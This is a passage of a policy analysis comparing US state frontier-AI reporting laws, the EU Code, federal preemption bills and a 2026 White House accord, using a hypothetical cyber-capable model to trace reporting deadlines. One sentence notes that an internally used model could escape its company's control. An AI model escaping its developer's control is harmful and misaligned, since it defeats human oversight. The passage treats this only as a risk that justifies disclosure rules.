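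The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials are doing their job. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has to publish anonymised totals of safety incidents every year from 2027. It doesn't have to say how many internal-use summaries it received, or whether a company stopped sending them. The annual reports from New York (starting in 2028) and Illinois (starting in 2029) could include this information, because they can cover anything officials consider relevant to safety.

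Legislators may not see the internal-use summaries either. SB 53 expressly lets officials send incident reports and employees' complaints to the Legislature and the governor, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents they can send. New York's S. 8828 lets the state's new AI office share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies, which could then notice if the office ignored a warning.

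An office could publish totals without the underlying reports, as GAO did for chemical plants. It might say, for example, that two of the six developers reporting to it had an internal model above their own cyber threshold. But with so few companies, people would try to guess which two.

### One cyber finding under each regime

Suppose that on 10 April 2028 a large American developer finds that its new model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. This crosses the cyber threshold in the developer's framework. The developer starts using the model internally and offers it to 40 partner firms, some of them European, on 1 August.

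No state requires an immediate report, because discovering a dangerous ability doesn't count as an incident. If the company sent its last quarterly summaries on 31 March, the next are due on 30 June. Officials in California, New York and Illinois could then learn of the finding, 81 days after the company did, but only if the company has assessed the risk from using the model internally. The laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a company that hasn't done an assessment has nothing to send, although it may be breaking its own framework.

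The company must publish a summary of its assessment and the result by 1 August, 113 days after the finding, because all three states count making a model available to partners for use as deployment, even if nobody else can buy it. It could withhold the names of vulnerable programs and the methods that worked, citing public safety. Giving the model to an outside evaluator in May wouldn't have triggered the duty, because the laws exclude access given mainly for evaluation.

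The Illinois auditor could later compare the public report with the full evidence. If the auditor delivered its report on 1 December, the public would get a redacted copy by 31 December.

Under the EU's Code, the AI Office would receive the full model report by 1 August, when the model reached the European partners. The office would learn much more than the American states, but possibly a month later. The European public might get a summary and could in any case read the one published for California.

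A slightly different finding could fall outside the state laws. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon can count, but hacking counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". If the threshold were about whether a model makes human criminals much faster, the company could argue that it didn't have to report the result. A model that breaks into networks on its own fits the definition better, but the company might still dispute that an attack would do $1 billion of damage.

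### Models used only inside the company

The state laws require public reports only about models that other people can use. If the developer in this example never released the model, these laws would never require it to tell the public what the model could do. Yet a model used only inside a company can also cause harm, for example if someone steals it or it escapes the company's control.

In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Anthropic published a system card in April, when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Someone who judged the state of AI only from system cards would therefore have been about two months behind. Anthropic described the unreleased Model 2 in its August risk report, but the state laws would have required only a confidential summary.

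A deadline tied to a launch can also make the report worse. Staff who must finish it before a product ships will be under pressure to hurry, and any test that might cause a delay becomes unpopular. A public report every three months, covering both released and internal models, would reduce that pressure. Some findings would be published late, but if discoveries were evenly spaced, the average wait would be about six weeks.

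The main objection to earlier disclosure is that it reveals more sensitive information. A report on an unreleased model may reveal to competitors what the company is about to sell and which research approach worked. It may also alert thieves that the model is worth stealing before the company has finished protecting it. After a release, customers can discover much of this for themselves, so a report reveals less that is new.

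The usual reply is that the developer can tell an authority first and the public later. The states' confidential summaries already cover the first step. The public version could follow after a fixed delay or when the model is released, whichever comes first.

The states' confidential reporting is fairly weak, though. A summary may leave out the evidence an expert would need, and none of the three state laws expressly authorizes officials to stop a company from using a model internally. Officials would also have to protect reports that would be valuable to foreign spies. California lets the developer replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one, while in New York the state's office must agree to any other schedule.

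The three laws also set no date for making confidential summaries public. New York could add one without a new law, because S. 8828 lets the state's AI office consider further reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could, for instance, try to require a developer to publish a short notice six months after it finds that an internal model has crossed one of its thresholds. The developer could still redact the dangerous parts.

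### Federal bills and the White House accord

Congress could replace much of this. The *Great American AI Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in draft in June 2026, would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models.

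By late November the leading House bill was the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The quoted phrase leaves unclear whether a law already in force counts as new.

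The Trump administration has also tried to limit state laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override some state laws. The administration has lobbied against new state laws as well. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

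The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that kept a cyber finding from the public would face no penalty under it. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed the accord and that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel in December that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for these laws, since their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The laws are also very similar. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has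 endorsed them as the basis for a national standard. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a three-year override of state laws.

The midterm elections made a complete override less likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought the form of AI legislation was still unclear. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, found support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but warned that divided government made their scope and timing uncertain.

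On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that more protective state laws would survive. Illinois's audit requirement would probably survive if the federal law required no audits. Publication rules would be harder to judge. If Congress made developers send complete reports to a federal agency but publish nothing, a state law requiring a short public summary would give residents more information but officials less, and a court might have to decide which law was more protective.
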